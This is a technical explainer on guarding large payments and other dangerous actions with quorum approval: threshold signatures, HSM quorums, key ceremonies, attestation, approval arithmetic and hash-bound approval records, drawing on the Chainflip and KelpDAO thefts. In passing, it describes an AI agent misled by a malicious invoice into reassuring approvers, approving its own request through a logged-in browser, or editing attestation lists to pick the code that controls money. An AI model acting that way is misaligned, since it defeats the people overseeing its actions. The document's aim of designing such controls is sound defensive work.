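A high threshold and sound mathematics may not help if the machines that hold the shares have the same fault. On 21 November 2026, an attacker emptied Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults. The Block's *Chainflip's losses climb to $12 million after protocol discloses 122.9 BTC theft* (2026) reported that up to 150 validators jointly held each signing key and that any signature required 100 of them. Chainflip replaced the keys every three days, and Trail of Bits had found Chainflip's FROST code more careful than that of its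 competitors.

Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), published two days after the theft, put the loss at about $12.6 million. The company's investigation indicates that the attacker copied key shares from validators' machines without attacking the signature scheme. The attacker registered a validator account with the minimum stake. The account never joined the group that holds the keys, but registration was enough for the other validators to accept network connections from it. Through those connections, the attacker exploited a memory flaw in a third-party networking library to run code on the validators' machines. Chainflip says it has not fully confirmed every step.

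If the account is right, the 100-of-150 rule offered far less protection than it appeared to, because the validators all ran the same library and an attack that worked on one would work on the others. Zhu and colleagues' "authority cut" would be 100 for this key, but that figure assumes that each break-in is a separate task. Here, one flaw may have been enough to break into every validator, which would be a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several approvers at once. Changing the keys every three days didn't help either, because the first theft came less than 20 hours after registration. Storing shares in hardware that won't release them would at least have made copying harder.

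Chainflip's automated monitor posted an alert to an internal channel at 06:49 UTC, eight minutes after the attacker took the first bitcoin. The monitor had produced false alarms during testing, so its alerts did not reach the people on call. The attacker emptied the Ethereum vault 22 minutes after the alert. A team member raised the alarm at 07:41, and the network had new keys by 08:22.

The new keys may not have ended the theft. About three hours later, someone moved another 10.5 bitcoin from an older Chainflip address. The Block first interpreted the transfer as Chainflip protecting its remaining funds, but Chainflip's report lists it as stolen. The old key probably still controlled that address, since replacing a key doesn't protect funds until the owner moves them to an address controlled by the new key.

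### Threshold signatures compared with multisig

Both thefts produced signatures that the blockchains accepted as genuine. A multisig would have left different evidence. The two methods differ in these ways:

| | Threshold signature | Multisig |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved? | The signature looks the same whichever holders took part | Each signature identifies a key |
| Changing members | New shares can keep the same public key, but old shares still work | The owner changes the list of keys, and removed keys stop counting |
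| Cost of checking | One signature, whatever the threshold | Grows with the number of signatures |
| Where it works | Wherever the ordinary signature works | Only where the verifier can count signatures |
| Software | All holders run the same signing protocol | Holders can use different software and even different signature schemes |

Accountability is the strongest argument for multisig. If an attacker had stolen 100 separate keys from Chainflip's validators, the forged transfer would have identified all 100, and investigators would have known which validators to examine. A threshold system can log the partial signatures, but an attacker who signs elsewhere leaves no entries in that log. In Chainflip's case, there was an accidental clue in the serial number that each withdrawal from the Ethereum vault carries. The number stood at about 315,000, but the thief's transfer had a 39-digit one.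 The Block cites an analysis that found no other such break in 299,677 signatures since 2023.

Changing members is also safer with multisig. With a split key, when an approver leaves the company, the others can create new shares of the same key, and the bank doesn't need to register anything. In the example, they could replace the line 7 + 5x with 7 + 9x. But the old shares 12 and 5 still give 7, so two former holders who kept theirs could sign for as long as the bank accepts the key. The company has to either trust them to delete the shares or generate a new key and have the bank withdraw the old one.

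Threshold signatures cost less than multisig and work with more systems. A Schnorr signature takes 64 bytes, so a list of 100 would take 6,400 bytes for every withdrawal, and users of a blockchain pay for that space. Bitcoin has built-in multisig, Ethereum needs a smart contract to count signatures, and a bank may offer neither. Threshold signing takes more work from the holders, whose devices have to exchange several messages while they are online together.

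The company can combine the two methods. Its approvers could each sign the payment with a personal key, which gives the auditor a record of who agreed, and then use their shares to produce the one signature that the bank checks. THORChain is considering a different combination for its vaults, a 2-of-2 multisig whose keys use different kinds of cryptography. An attacker would have to break both, so the flaws in GG20 alone would not have been enough.

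### Standards and quantum computers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is collecting threshold schemes for public examination. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) ask for schemes whose output is interchangeable with that of an ordinary scheme, so that a verifier can't tell that several parties made a signature. Submitters must provide open code, test results and a proof of security against participants who actively cheat. NIST aims to produce reference material and a report on the schemes, which may inform later standards. The call does not itself create a standard, so a company buying a threshold product in 2026 can't ask for one that NIST has approved under the call.

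Teams had to submit a short preview and give a talk before they could submit a full package. By October 2026, NIST had received 60 previews in three rounds. The previews include FROST, several versions of threshold ECDSA, and DKLS, one of the schemes that THORChain plans to adopt because it avoids Paillier encryption. NIST had not yet confirmed the deadlines for full packages. Public analysis will follow the submissions and may well catch errors like those in THORChain's software. It is less likely to catch a flaw in a networking library added later, which seems to be how Chainflip lost its shares.

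A large enough quantum computer could work out a Schnorr or ECDSA private key from its public key. NIST has standardised replacements, including ML-DSA, whose security rests on problems about grids of points known as lattices. As in Schnorr, an ML-DSA signer adds a random value to a challenge times the key. But the signer must then check that the result is small enough and start again if it isn't, because results outside the range would leak information about the key. A group of signers has to make that check on a sum that none of them can see, and failed attempts must not reveal anything either. At least three teams, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, have submitted previews of threshold ML-DSA to NIST. Two of the three report patents or pending patents that may apply. Another NIST standard, SLH-DSA, is even harder to split efficiently, because it is built from hash functions and lacks the simple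 addition that lets holders combine their parts.

A proposal from July 2026 avoids the problem by separating approval from authorisation. Each approver signs the operation with any ordinary signature scheme, such as ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. The quorum also uses Shamir shares of a secret to compute a seal valid only for that operation, and the enforcement point requires both the signatures and the seal. An attacker who stole enough signing keys but none of the shares couldn't make the seal, and fewer shares than the threshold reveal nothing about the secret, even to a quantum computer. Switching signature schemes would require new keys for the approvers but wouldn't change how they produce the seal.

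However, a bank or blockchain would not recognise a seal as a signature, so the design works only where the company controls the software that checks the seal, such as a smart contract or a hardware security module. If the bank accepts only ordinary signatures, a device behind the gate still has to hold the complete bank key and use it once the seal is valid.

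## Keeping keys in hardware modules that require several officers

The device behind the gate is usually a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that generates, stores and uses keys. When the payment software sends it a payment to sign, the HSM returns the signature but not the key. A good HSM erases its keys if someone opens the case. Keeping the key inside the HSM matters most after a break-in. The THORChain attacker rebuilt a whole key and could then sign without the other validators. An intruder on the company's payment server could misuse the bank key only until the company cut the server's connection to the HSM.

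HSMs can export keys in encrypted form, which is called wrapping, so that owners can back them up. Ripple, a payments company, stores the encrypted keys of its custody product in an ordinary database and keeps in the HSM only the master key that decrypts them. Wrapping can also leak a key. According to AWS's *Generate a symmetric AES key with CloudHSM CLI*, a new key on CloudHSM, AWS's rented HSM service, is extractable (its owner may wrap it) unless the creator changes the setting. With the commands in AWS's *Reference for CloudHSM CLI commands*, a dishonest owner could import a public key made elsewhere, wrap an extractable payment key under it, and then decrypt the payment key on a laptop with the matching private key. The company can prevent this by creating the payment key as non-extractable.

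### What FIPS 140-3 validation tests

The US and Canadian governments require the cryptographic products they use to meet the FIPS 140-3 standard. An accredited laboratory tests each product, and a joint programme of NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reviews the results and issues a certificate. The laboratory checks, among other things, that the algorithms give correct results, that the product tests itself for faults, and that keys cannot leave by an undocumented route.

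The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires little more than correctly implemented, approved algorithms. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering, and separate roles for operators. At Level 3, the product must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens it and must identify each operator individually. Level 4 adds stronger physical protection, including protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages. Most HSMs that protect payments or certificates are at Level 3.

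A certificate covers particular versions of hardware and firmware running in an approved mode, so an update can leave a device uncovered. NIST scheduled the remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list in September 2026, so a buyer should check which standard a product is certified under. No security level requires several officers to approve a signature, so a Level 3 HSM can keep its certificate even if one stolen password is enough to make it sign.

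### Administering the device and using the key

HSM makers use "quorum" for two controls. One requires several officers to administer the device, for example to add a user or change a setting. The other requires several people to approve each use of a key. A company that mistakes the first for the second will leave its payment software able to sign without anyone's approval.

Some of Thales's Luna HSMs can require several officers to log in. Officers plug physical keys into a handheld device wired directly to the HSM. According to Thales's *Multifactor Quorum Authentication*, this is the only way to reach the administrative functions, so malware that records typing on a computer captures nothing useful. When officers set up the HSM, they can split the login secret over several physical keys. As Thales's *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)* explains, the handheld device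 puts the secret back together and passes it on whole, so the HSM does not count the officers itself. Once officers have opened the relevant part of the HSM, programs can usually keep signing with a password. Luna also offers authorisation for individual cryptographic keys, but Thales's *Per-Key Authorization API* describes this as a password too, which rules out a quorum.

CloudHSM offers both controls. It separates admins, who manage accounts, from crypto users, who use keys. According to AWS's *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI*, the admin quorum covers creating and deleting users, changing passwords and changing the quorum itself. Each key can also have a management quorum, for operations such as sharing or wrapping it, and a usage quorum for signing. The company could share the payment key with its five approvers and set the usage quorum to three and the management quorum to four.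 Each can be set as high as eight.

The admin quorum still matters to a company that cares only about signatures. An admin can't sign with the payment key but can change a crypto user's password and perhaps log in as that user. If the key has a usage quorum, the admin still shouldn't be able to sign, because approvals also require the approvers' private keys. Without a usage quorum, the new password might be enough to sign a payment to anyone.

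Some dangerous operations seem to fall outside both controls. AWS's list of operations that a quorum can cover omits key deletion, and the only key use it includes is signing, so a quorum would not protect a key that decrypts backups. If the backups in the vault that the agent asked to delete are encrypted, destroying their only decryption key would also make them unrecoverable. The company therefore needs to keep the agent from deleting that key too.

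### How officers approve an operation in CloudHSM

The older CloudHSM management utility has the fullest worked example, with five officers of whom any two must approve. AWS now recommends a newer client, which uses the same method of signed tokens with different commands. The steps are:

1. Each officer generates a key pair and registers the public key with the HSM. In the newer client, AWS's *Register a user's token-sign quorum strategy using CloudHSM CLI* has the officer log in first and supply a token signed with the private key, which proves possession of it.
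2. An officer sets the minimum number of approvals to two. From then on, any attempt by one officer to create a user fails.
3. An officer who wants to create a user logs in and asks the HSM for a quorum token, a small file that names the officer and the type of service it is for.
4. Two officers sign the token's SHA-256 hash with their private keys, on their own computers. The requester may be one of the two.
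5. The requester lists the approvers and their signature files in an approval file and submits it. The HSM checks the signatures and records two approvals out of two.
6. The requester creates the user. The HSM then discards the token, and a second operation fails until the officers approve a new one.

This prevents one officer from acting alone and anyone from reusing an approval, but it doesn't establish which operation the officers approved. AWS says that one token allows its holder to create a user, delete a user or change another user's password. If an officer signs a token so that a colleague can add a new employee, the HSM would also accept that token for deleting a user instead. The colleague could delete the account that owns the payment key, and AWS warns that nobody could then use the key.

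The expiry rule is also weaker than it appears, because the requester can still use a token after its displayed validity time, 506 seconds in the example, has run out. The token stops working when the requester logs out or the connection drops.

A threshold of two requires only one person besides the requester, because the requester's own signature counts. If signing tokens work the same way and the company lets its payment software both request and approve them, the software and two people can meet a threshold of three. To require three people, the company should either give the software no approval key or raise the threshold to four.

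According to AWS, changing the threshold takes as many approvals as the current threshold requires, provided that the company has also raised the separate quorum that guards this setting. AWS notes that an admin threshold can't go below two once set, but that restoring a cluster from an earlier backup brings back the earlier value. An attacker with one officer's login and permission to restore backups could use an old backup to lower the threshold, so the company should require several people to approve restoring backups too. AWS also recommends having at least two more officers than the threshold to avoid a lock-out, and the company's 3-of-5 rule exactly meets this minimum.

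Officers' private keys need protection too. According to AWS, CloudHSM uses one key per officer for multi-factor login and quorum approval, so a thief who copies that key gets both the second login factor and the ability to approve requests as that officer.

### The DNS root key ceremony

For a few keys, the owners also protect the HSM with people, safes and a written script. The best-documented example is the key at the root of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Digital signatures let computers detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures starts from this key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the DNS, keeps the key in HSMs in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

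Each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from the internet community who don't work for ICANN. At least three of the seven must take part before the HSM will sign. The ceremony takes place about four times a year and follows a numbered script:

1. ICANN staff open two safes, one with the HSMs and the other with the officers' credentials. Each officer has a key to a deposit box inside the second safe and takes out a sealed bag.
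2. The participants compare the serial numbers on the bags with the record of the last ceremony. A mismatch would suggest that someone had opened a bag in between.
3. The administrator starts a laptop that has no hard disk and no network connection, using software whose hash the participants check.
4. A representative of Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, reads out the hash of the request to be signed, and the others compare it with the hash on the screen.
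5. The officers activate the HSM, which signs the request.
6. Everything goes back into new sealed bags and then into the safes.

An internal witness records the time of each step and any departure from the script. ICANN streams the ceremony and publishes the annotated script, so outsiders can check whether participants followed it. Recovery is stricter and requires five of seven other volunteers to combine their shares of the secret that decrypts the key's backup.

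The ceremony can be slow because it produces signatures months in advance. The root key signs about three months' worth of everyday keys, which Verisign then uses to sign the DNS data without the officers. This margin helped in 2020. In February, a failed safe lock delayed the ceremony by several days. In April, the pandemic kept officers from travelling, so some of them sent their deposit box keys to ICANN in sealed bags and followed by video, and ICANN produced signatures for nine months instead of three. The quorum consented, but staff had the keys to the boxes that day, and the officers relied on seals, cameras and witnesses to catch any misuse.

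A ceremony would take too long for the company's payments, but it suits rarer events such as creating the bank key, making a backup or replacing an officer. When the company creates the key, someone at the bank could read back the hash of the public key the bank has registered, and the officers could compare it with the hash of the public key the HSM produced. This would keep an administrator from registering a different key unnoticed.

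### Why an HSM signs what it receives

After the HSM has checked the caller's login and counted the approvals, it signs the bytes it receives. AWS's *Generate a signature with the ECDSA mechanism in CloudHSM CLI* describes a command that accepts either the data or a precomputed hash of it. The HSM can't read an amount or account number from a hash. The approval file is a separate input, and the command has no option that ties it to a particular payment. Suppose three officers approve one signature for the $2 million invoice, and an intruder on the payment server substitutes the hash of a transfer to another account. The HSM would probably sign that hash, and the bank would receive a valid signature for the intruder's transfer.

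In December 2022, Microsoft disclosed that developer accounts in its hardware programme had submitted malicious Windows drivers and obtained Microsoft's signature on them. Attackers used the drivers on machines they had already broken into. They did not need to steal Microsoft's key because its signing process accepted their files, so a better HSM would have made no difference.

### Signing rules, secure enclaves and remote attestation

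Some HSMs apply more complex rules before they use a key. Securosys, a Swiss manufacturer, lets an owner attach a policy to each key that defines groups of approvers, each with its own quorum. One of its examples allows signing by two of five board members or four of seven security officers. The policy can also require a delay. Each approver is identified by a public key, so an approver can be a program. In another example, a fraud detection engine can block the key on its own. The company could require signatures from three people and from a policy engine that has compared the payment with the invoice. The HSM would verify all four signatures but would not read the invoice.

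Checking a payment's content where the key is kept requires code there that can read the payment. Some HSMs accept small programs written by the customer. A secure enclave is more flexible. It is a protected area of a processor that runs a program in memory that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator is supposed to be able to read or change. The enclave would receive the whole payment, verify the approvers' signatures on it, apply the limits and then sign. An intruder on the surrounding server could withhold payments but not alter an approved one.

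The bank key should go only to an enclave that runs the right program, which remote attestation can verify. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the loaded code, called a measurement. The service that holds the key sends a fresh random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing both the number and the measurement. The service checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the number is the one it sent, and that the measurement is on its approved list. It can then release the key to the enclave or accept signing requests from it.

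Attestation identifies the code that started but doesn't show that the code is correct. If the approved program has a flaw that lets an attacker take it over through a network connection, as Chainflip's library apparently did, the measurement will still match. Attackers may also target the list of approved measurements. Every new release of the payment software has a new measurement, so an agent that can both deploy releases and edit the list can choose the code that controls the money. Changes to the list should require the same three approvals as a large payment.

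The processor's protection can also fail. TEE.fail, an attack presented in October 2025, used less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. The researchers recovered attestation keys from Intel processors, and an attacker with such a key can forge reports for code that no enclave is running. The attack needs physical access to the server, which Intel and AMD exclude from the threats they say their enclaves resist. The risk is therefore greater when an unknown operator runs the machine than when the company keeps it in its own locked room.

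### Choosing between an HSM and shared keys

A company can use multi-party computation (MPC) instead of a single guarded device. In MPC, several machines hold shares of the key and sign jointly without assembling it. The company can also combine the two approaches by keeping each share in its own HSM or enclave. Ordinary HSM commands don't include the steps of most threshold protocols, so this usually needs custom code or specialised products.

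If the company makes a few large payments a day and its bank accepts signatures from an HSM, a usage quorum with a separate check on the payment's content is probably the simplest choice. MPC makes more sense when the approvers belong to different organisations, or when no one would trust whoever runs the single device. Combining the two is justified for keys whose theft would cause catastrophic and permanent harm.

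| | HSM with a quorum | MPC shares | Shares kept in HSMs or enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Very fast for software; with a quorum for each signature, as fast as the approvers respond | Usually seconds or less once enough holders are online, plus the approvers' time | Similar to MPC, sometimes slower because of the hardware |
| Recovery | Restore a backup, which often needs the same maker's device and enough officers | Any quorum of holders can keep signing and replace a lost share | Holders can cover for a failed device, but each device also needs a backup plan |
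| Insider risk | One person who controls an approved caller may change what the HSM signs; weak settings can let an owner export the key | An insider needs a quorum of shares, but one software flaw may expose them all | Copying shares is harder, but a flaw in the shared signing code can still affect every holder |
| Vendor dependence | High: a non-extractable key can't move to another maker, so changing maker means a new key | Depends on the library or service; the company should have a tested way to leave | Highest: both hardware and protocol must work together, though different makers can supply the devices |

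## Choosing who approves and how many approvals to require

An HSM or a threshold signature enforces whatever rule the company sets, so the protection depends on who the approvers are and how many must approve. The company started by requiring approval from three of five employees, and we can compare that rule with others using some arithmetic.

### Calculating the odds

Suppose an attacker has a chance p of gaining control of any one approver during a year, through a stolen device, a bribe or a trick, and that success with one doesn't change the odds with the others. The chance that the attacker controls at least m of the n approvers, and can therefore approve anything, is

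P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from m to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Take p = 2% and a 2-of-3 rule. The attacker could control exactly two approvers, with a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 = 0.001176, or all three, with a probability of 0.02³ = 0.000008. The total is about 0.12%. The same sum for a 3-of-5 rule gives about 0.008%, or one chance in 13,000.

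The formula also gives the chance of reaching enough approvers if p is the chance of reaching each one. If each approver is reachable 90% of the time, a 2-of-3 rule has a quorum 97.2% of the time and a 3-of-5 rule has one 99.1% of the time. The larger group does better on both counts because it requires one more approval and still works with one more person unavailable.

These figures assume that approvers fail independently, which is rarely true. A single fault, such as a compromised signing page that all of them use, can make every approver fail at once. An attacker who altered such a page stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. If a fault of this kind has probability c, the total risk is c + (1 − c) · P. The third column below shows this total for c = 1%.

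| Rule | Attacker controls a quorum | Same, with a 1% shared fault | Enough approvers reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 2% | 2.98% | 90% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 1.12% | 97.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 1.01% | 99.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00008% | 1.00% | 91.9% |
| 7-of-10 | Below 0.0000001% | 1.00% | 98.7% |

With the shared fault, every rule that needs more than one approval fails about 1% of the time. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 would barely lower that rate and would leave about one request in 12 without enough approvers. Reducing the chance of the shared fault from 1% to 0.1% would cut the risk under the 3-of-5 rule to about 0.11%, so the company should do that first.

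The inputs are guesses, and 2% is probably too low for a company that attackers consider worth a long campaign. According to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026), attackers spent several weeks deceiving the multisig signers of Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency platform that lost $285 million in April 2026. A trick that works on one signer may well work on the next, which also breaks the assumption that signers fail independently.

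In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) describe an approval gate for robots controlled by language models. It requires one approval for low-risk actions, two for riskier ones and t-of-n for the most dangerous. They prove that an attacker who controls fewer than t approvers has a negligible chance of getting an unauthorised high-risk action through. The proof assumes that the approval keys are independent and securely stored, which can't be verified mathematically.

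A shared weakness can defeat a multisig without affecting every signer. SEAL (2026), a security group that helps respond to cryptocurrency thefts, gives the example of a 3-of-5 multisig in which four people use the same custodian, a firm that holds keys for them. Anyone who breaks into the custodian gets four approvals. If the chance of a break-in is 2%, the multisig is no safer than a single signer, and its risk is about 250 times the table's figure for 3-of-5.

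### KelpDAO's threshold of one

KelpDAO issues a cryptocurrency token called rsETH and ran a bridge that moved it between blockchains. One blockchain can't read another's records, so a bridge relies on outside services, called verifiers, to watch the first blockchain and sign a statement that a transfer has taken place. KelpDAO's bridge used LayerZero's messaging system, which lets each customer choose its verifiers. KelpDAO required only one, run by LayerZero itself. On 18 April 2026, that verifier signed a statement about a transfer that had never happened, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

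LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the theft to 6 March, when an attacker persuaded a LayerZero developer to download a malicious code repository. The malware stole session keys, which a computer keeps after a successful login, so the company's compulsory multi-factor login didn't stop the attacker. The attacker used the keys to reach two of the servers that supplied the verifier with blockchain data, and altered the software in their memory so that they sent false data to the verifier but correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. The verifier also used outside data providers, but on the day of the theft the attacker flooded them with traffic until they stopped responding, and the verifier fell back on the two compromised servers.

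The attacker never obtained a signing key. LayerZero's verifier was itself a group of servers whose signatures a smart contract counted, but they all relied on the same data, so one set of false data could deceive them all. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, described the two data servers as "independent nodes running on separate clusters", but the attacker reached both through one developer's stolen session.

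A second verifier would have helped only if it had a different operator and different data. SEAL advises LayerZero's customers to ask their verifiers' operators whether the same company runs more than one of them. It also warns about systems that "fail open", which continue with fewer checks when some are unavailable, because an attacker can disable checks until one is left. If the supplier database is down, the company's payment gate should hold the payment rather than accept the agent's own copy of the supplier's details.

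The two companies disagree about who chose the single verifier. LayerZero says KelpDAO started with two and later dropped one. KelpDAO says LayerZero staff reviewed the setup over eight meetings and never flagged it as a serious risk, according to Unchained. Unchained also reports that an independent researcher could not establish the original configuration. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) cites an analysis that found a single verifier in 47% of about 2,665 active LayerZero applications. In May, LayerZero (2026) conceded that it had been a mistake to act as the only verifier for high-value transactions, and it now refuses to do so.

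Runtime Verification points out that KelpDAO had audited its smart contracts, but the audits didn't cover the number of verifiers, which was a configuration setting. A company can make the same mistake if it tests its approval gate's code but never checks that the live threshold still matches the number of approvals it chose.

### Choosing approvers who fail separately

To find shared faults, the company can list what each of its five approvers depends on, including their manager, phone, login service, approval app and source of information. For each entry, it then counts the approvals an attacker would gain by controlling it. If any entry yields three approvals, an attacker needs to control only that entry, as if the threshold were one. The five employees would probably fail this test because they all use the company's login service, and one administrator could reset all their passwords.

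An approver from another organisation, such as an outside accountant or a non-executive director, avoids the login problem and is harder for one senior manager to pressure. But outsiders know less about the business and may approve whatever looks plausible. One or two outsiders among the five approvers is a reasonable compromise. A 3-of-5 rule lets three insiders approve a payment without an outsider, so for the largest payments the company could require at least one of the three approvals to come from outside.

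Approvers should use a device reserved for approvals, since malware usually arrives through other work, as it did at LayerZero. LayerZero also disclosed that one of its multisig signers had once used their company approval device for a personal trade. The company removed the signer and replaced the wallets.

Software needs some variety too, as the Chainflip theft suggests. LayerZero is writing a second version of its verifier in another programming language and will require both versions to agree. It is also raising its own multisig from 3-of-5 to 7-of-10. On the table's assumptions, that change does almost nothing to protect against a shared fault and slightly lowers the chance of reaching a quorum. The signers' private checks probably matter more. Each signer has built a program to look for suspicious transactions and doesn't tell the others what it checks. This makes it harder for an attacker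 to design a transaction that passes, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the checks are any good.

Approvers' sources of information are the hardest thing to keep separate. If all three approvers compare the $2 million payment with the same altered invoice, they repeat one check three times. Instead, one could phone the supplier on a number recorded before the invoice arrived, another could check the contract, and the third could confirm with the warehouse that the goods came. For the backup vault, one approver could look at the latest restore test while another asks the database team what else depends on the vault.

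### Separating duties

A company also needs rules about who may do what, a practice known as separation of duties. Three matter most for an agent's requests.

The first rule is that the requester never approves. When an agent makes the request, the person who gave it the task should count as a requester too. Otherwise, an employee could tell the agent to pay a friend's company and then supply one of the three approvals. If the employee is one of the five approvers, this rule leaves only four, and the chance of reaching three approvers falls from 99.1% to 94.8%. Adding a sixth approver would bring the chance back to 99.1% for such requests.

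The second rule is that changing the list of approvers, or the threshold, must take at least as many approvals as the most dangerous action the list protects. KelpDAO's bridge broke this rule because one ordinary account, with no multisig contract behind it, could change the bridge's verifiers. LayerZero calls this account the delegate. LayerZero's verifier was stricter, since only a quorum of the existing signers could change the list of signers. LayerZero now recommends a multisig for the delegate too. It also advises customers to set their configuration explicitly, because the security of an application that uses LayerZero's defaults depends on whoever controls them.

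Finally, no agent should hold an approver's credential. An agent may gain an approver's access without being given a password, because many companies let agents read mailboxes or work in a browser where an employee is already logged in. An agent in an approver's browser may be able to press the approve button on its own request. The company should therefore keep agents off approval devices and require a physical act for each approval. If another AI system reviews requests, it can be allowed to reject them, but its approval should not count towards the three required approvals, because one misleading document could deceive both systems.

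### Proving that the right person approved

The gate needs evidence that an approval came from the named person, and the common methods differ in what they establish.

| Method | What it establishes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed code | Someone could read the approver's email | A fake login page passes the code to a thief, or an agent reads the mailbox |
| Hardware security key | Someone touched the approver's registered device | A thief takes the key and learns its PIN, or malware changes the request before the touch |
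| Biometric check | A face or fingerprint matched the approver's record | A fake fools the sensor, or the request changes after the match |

Emailed codes are cheap and need no special equipment, but they are the weakest choice when the requester is an agent, because agents often have access to email. AWS's approval service also uses one-time codes. A hardware security key holds a private key and signs a fresh challenge when its owner touches it. The browser adds the website's address to the signed data, so a signature given to a fake site won't work on the real one. The gate can also derive the challenge from the action hash, which ties the signature to one request. Most of these keys have no screen, so the owner still relies on the computer to show the request.

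In March 2026, IBM described a service built with Auth0, a login company, and Yubico, a maker of hardware keys. A policy engine checks each action that an IBM agent proposes and sends high-risk ones to a person through a separate channel, with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, the person must also touch a Yubico key. The touch shows only that someone had the key, although IBM says it proves that a specific person authorised the action. The announcement describes one approver per action and doesn't mention a quorum, so a company that wants three approvers would need to ask whether the service supports that.

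Oracle's plans of 28 October 2026 would let companies require an authorised employee's biometric check before an agent carries out a sensitive operation, according to the behavioural scientist Tsipursky in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*. Tsipursky objects that a face match identifies the person but not what they agreed to. He imagines an employee who approves a machinery order, after which the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and the delivery address. Her face still matches, but she never approved the changed order. He proposes cancelling an approval after a material change and limiting how long it lasts. Signing a hash of the action with a short expiry time would do both. An emerging standard, the Human Approval and Presence Specification, attempts to link proof of a live person to one particular action.

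For the $2 million payment, the best choice is probably a hardware key for each approver, unlocked with a PIN or fingerprint. The company also has to protect the process for replacing a lost key. If the help desk will register a new key after a phone call, an attacker can call and have their own key registered. Registering a replacement changes who can approve, so it should need the same quorum as changing the list of approvers.

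### Waiting for people

Whichever way the gate counts approvals, people take far longer to respond than the cryptography takes to run. Chepuri and Srivastava expect supervisors' response times to be the main delay in their robot gate, though they did not measure those times.

The wait depends on the slowest approver needed to meet the threshold. Suppose the five approvers would answer a request after 5 minutes, 20 minutes, one hour, three hours and the next morning. A threshold of two would be met in 20 minutes, three in an hour and four in three hours. Adding approvers without raising the threshold tends to shorten the wait, but it also gives an attacker more people to target.

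Slow answers also conflict with short expiry times. Tsipursky gives five minutes as an example of a narrow permission. If each approval expired after five minutes, the first two in this example would lapse long before the third arrived. The company could instead allow a few hours to collect approvals and require the payment to run within five minutes of the last one. This works for the payment because the action hash fixes its details. It is less suitable for the backup vault, which may stop being redundant during the wait. The three approvers for that request should join a call, check the other copies together and approve within the same few minutes.

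## Tying each approval to one exact action that approvers can read

Three people who approve within the same few minutes can still approve the wrong thing, because a signature covers only the data that the approver's device receives. That data should identify exactly one action. The CloudHSM quorum tokens described earlier don't do this, because an officer who signs one to add a user also approves deleting a user. In a stricter gate, each approver signs an approval record, a short file that identifies the exact action and the conditions under which the approval counts.

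### From a payment to a hash

The payment software first writes the payment as a list of named values, such as the amount, currency, account number and invoice reference. Reordering the values or adding spaces would change the hash, even though the payment is the same. Every program therefore converts the list to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it, before hashing it. For JSON, a common text format for tool calls, RFC 8785 defines a canonical form that sorts the fields by name and removes the extra spaces.

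Programs should also reject any request that contains the same field twice. If a payment listed two amounts, the approver's screen might display the first while the payment software sent the second.

The values must identify things that can't change after approval. Suppose the payment names only "supplier 118" and the software looks up the bank account when it pays. An attacker could edit the supplier's entry after three people had approved, and the hash would still match. The hashed data should therefore include the account number. A request to delete the backup vault should list the backups it currently holds. A request to deploy a release should include the hash of the software, since anyone with access could move a label such as "latest" to a different version.

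### The fields of an approval record

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, gives a sample record for a $2.4 million wire transfer. Adapted to the company's $2 million payment, the record has these fields:

| Field | Value for the payment | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action hash | SHA-256 of the canonical payment | Using the approval for a different payment |
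| Policy version | "Payments over $100,000, version 12", with a hash of the policy | Counting the approval under a rule that has since changed |
| Requester | The company's agent | Approving one's own request |
| Approver and role | A named person, as finance director | Approval by someone the policy doesn't list |
| Destination | The address of the payment service | Using the approval in another system |
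| Attempt number | Random, the same for all approvers | Combining approvals from separate attempts |
| One-time number | Random, different for each approver | Using the approval twice |
| Issue and expiry times | 17:21 and 17:36 | Using an old approval |

The attempt number matters when a request restarts. Suppose two people approve the payment, a third raises a doubt, and the company starts again. Without an attempt number, the two earlier approvals would still count, and one new signature would complete the quorum. The payment service, or another component it trusts, has to choose the number, because the agent could otherwise reuse the old one.

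To ensure that approvals work only once, the payment software must also keep a list of those it has used and add to it in the same step that accepts the payment. Two payment servers with separate lists could each accept the same approvals and pay the supplier twice. The first version of Schrock's document, from June 2026, required that nobody use an authorisation more than once "globally". The August version guarantees this only among systems that share one list.

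The agent can give a reason for its request using one of six codes, such as "irreversibility" or "magnitude", and up to 280 characters of text. The approver's signature covers the reason, but Schrock treats it as a claim, not proof. An agent that has read a malicious invoice could use the text to reassure the approvers.

### Changing one digit

Suppose three people approve a payment of $2,000,000.00, and an intruder then changes the amount to $3,000,000.00. The hash of the altered payment doesn't match the action hash in the three approval records, so the payment software rejects the payment.

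The intruder could also write the new hash into the records, but each approver signed a hash of the whole record, so the signatures would no longer be valid. The intruder would need three new signatures.

The check can also reject a harmless change. Schrock's example stores the amount as text, so "2000000" and "2000000.00" have different hashes even though the amounts are equal. The company would spend some time collecting new approvals, but it would lose no money.

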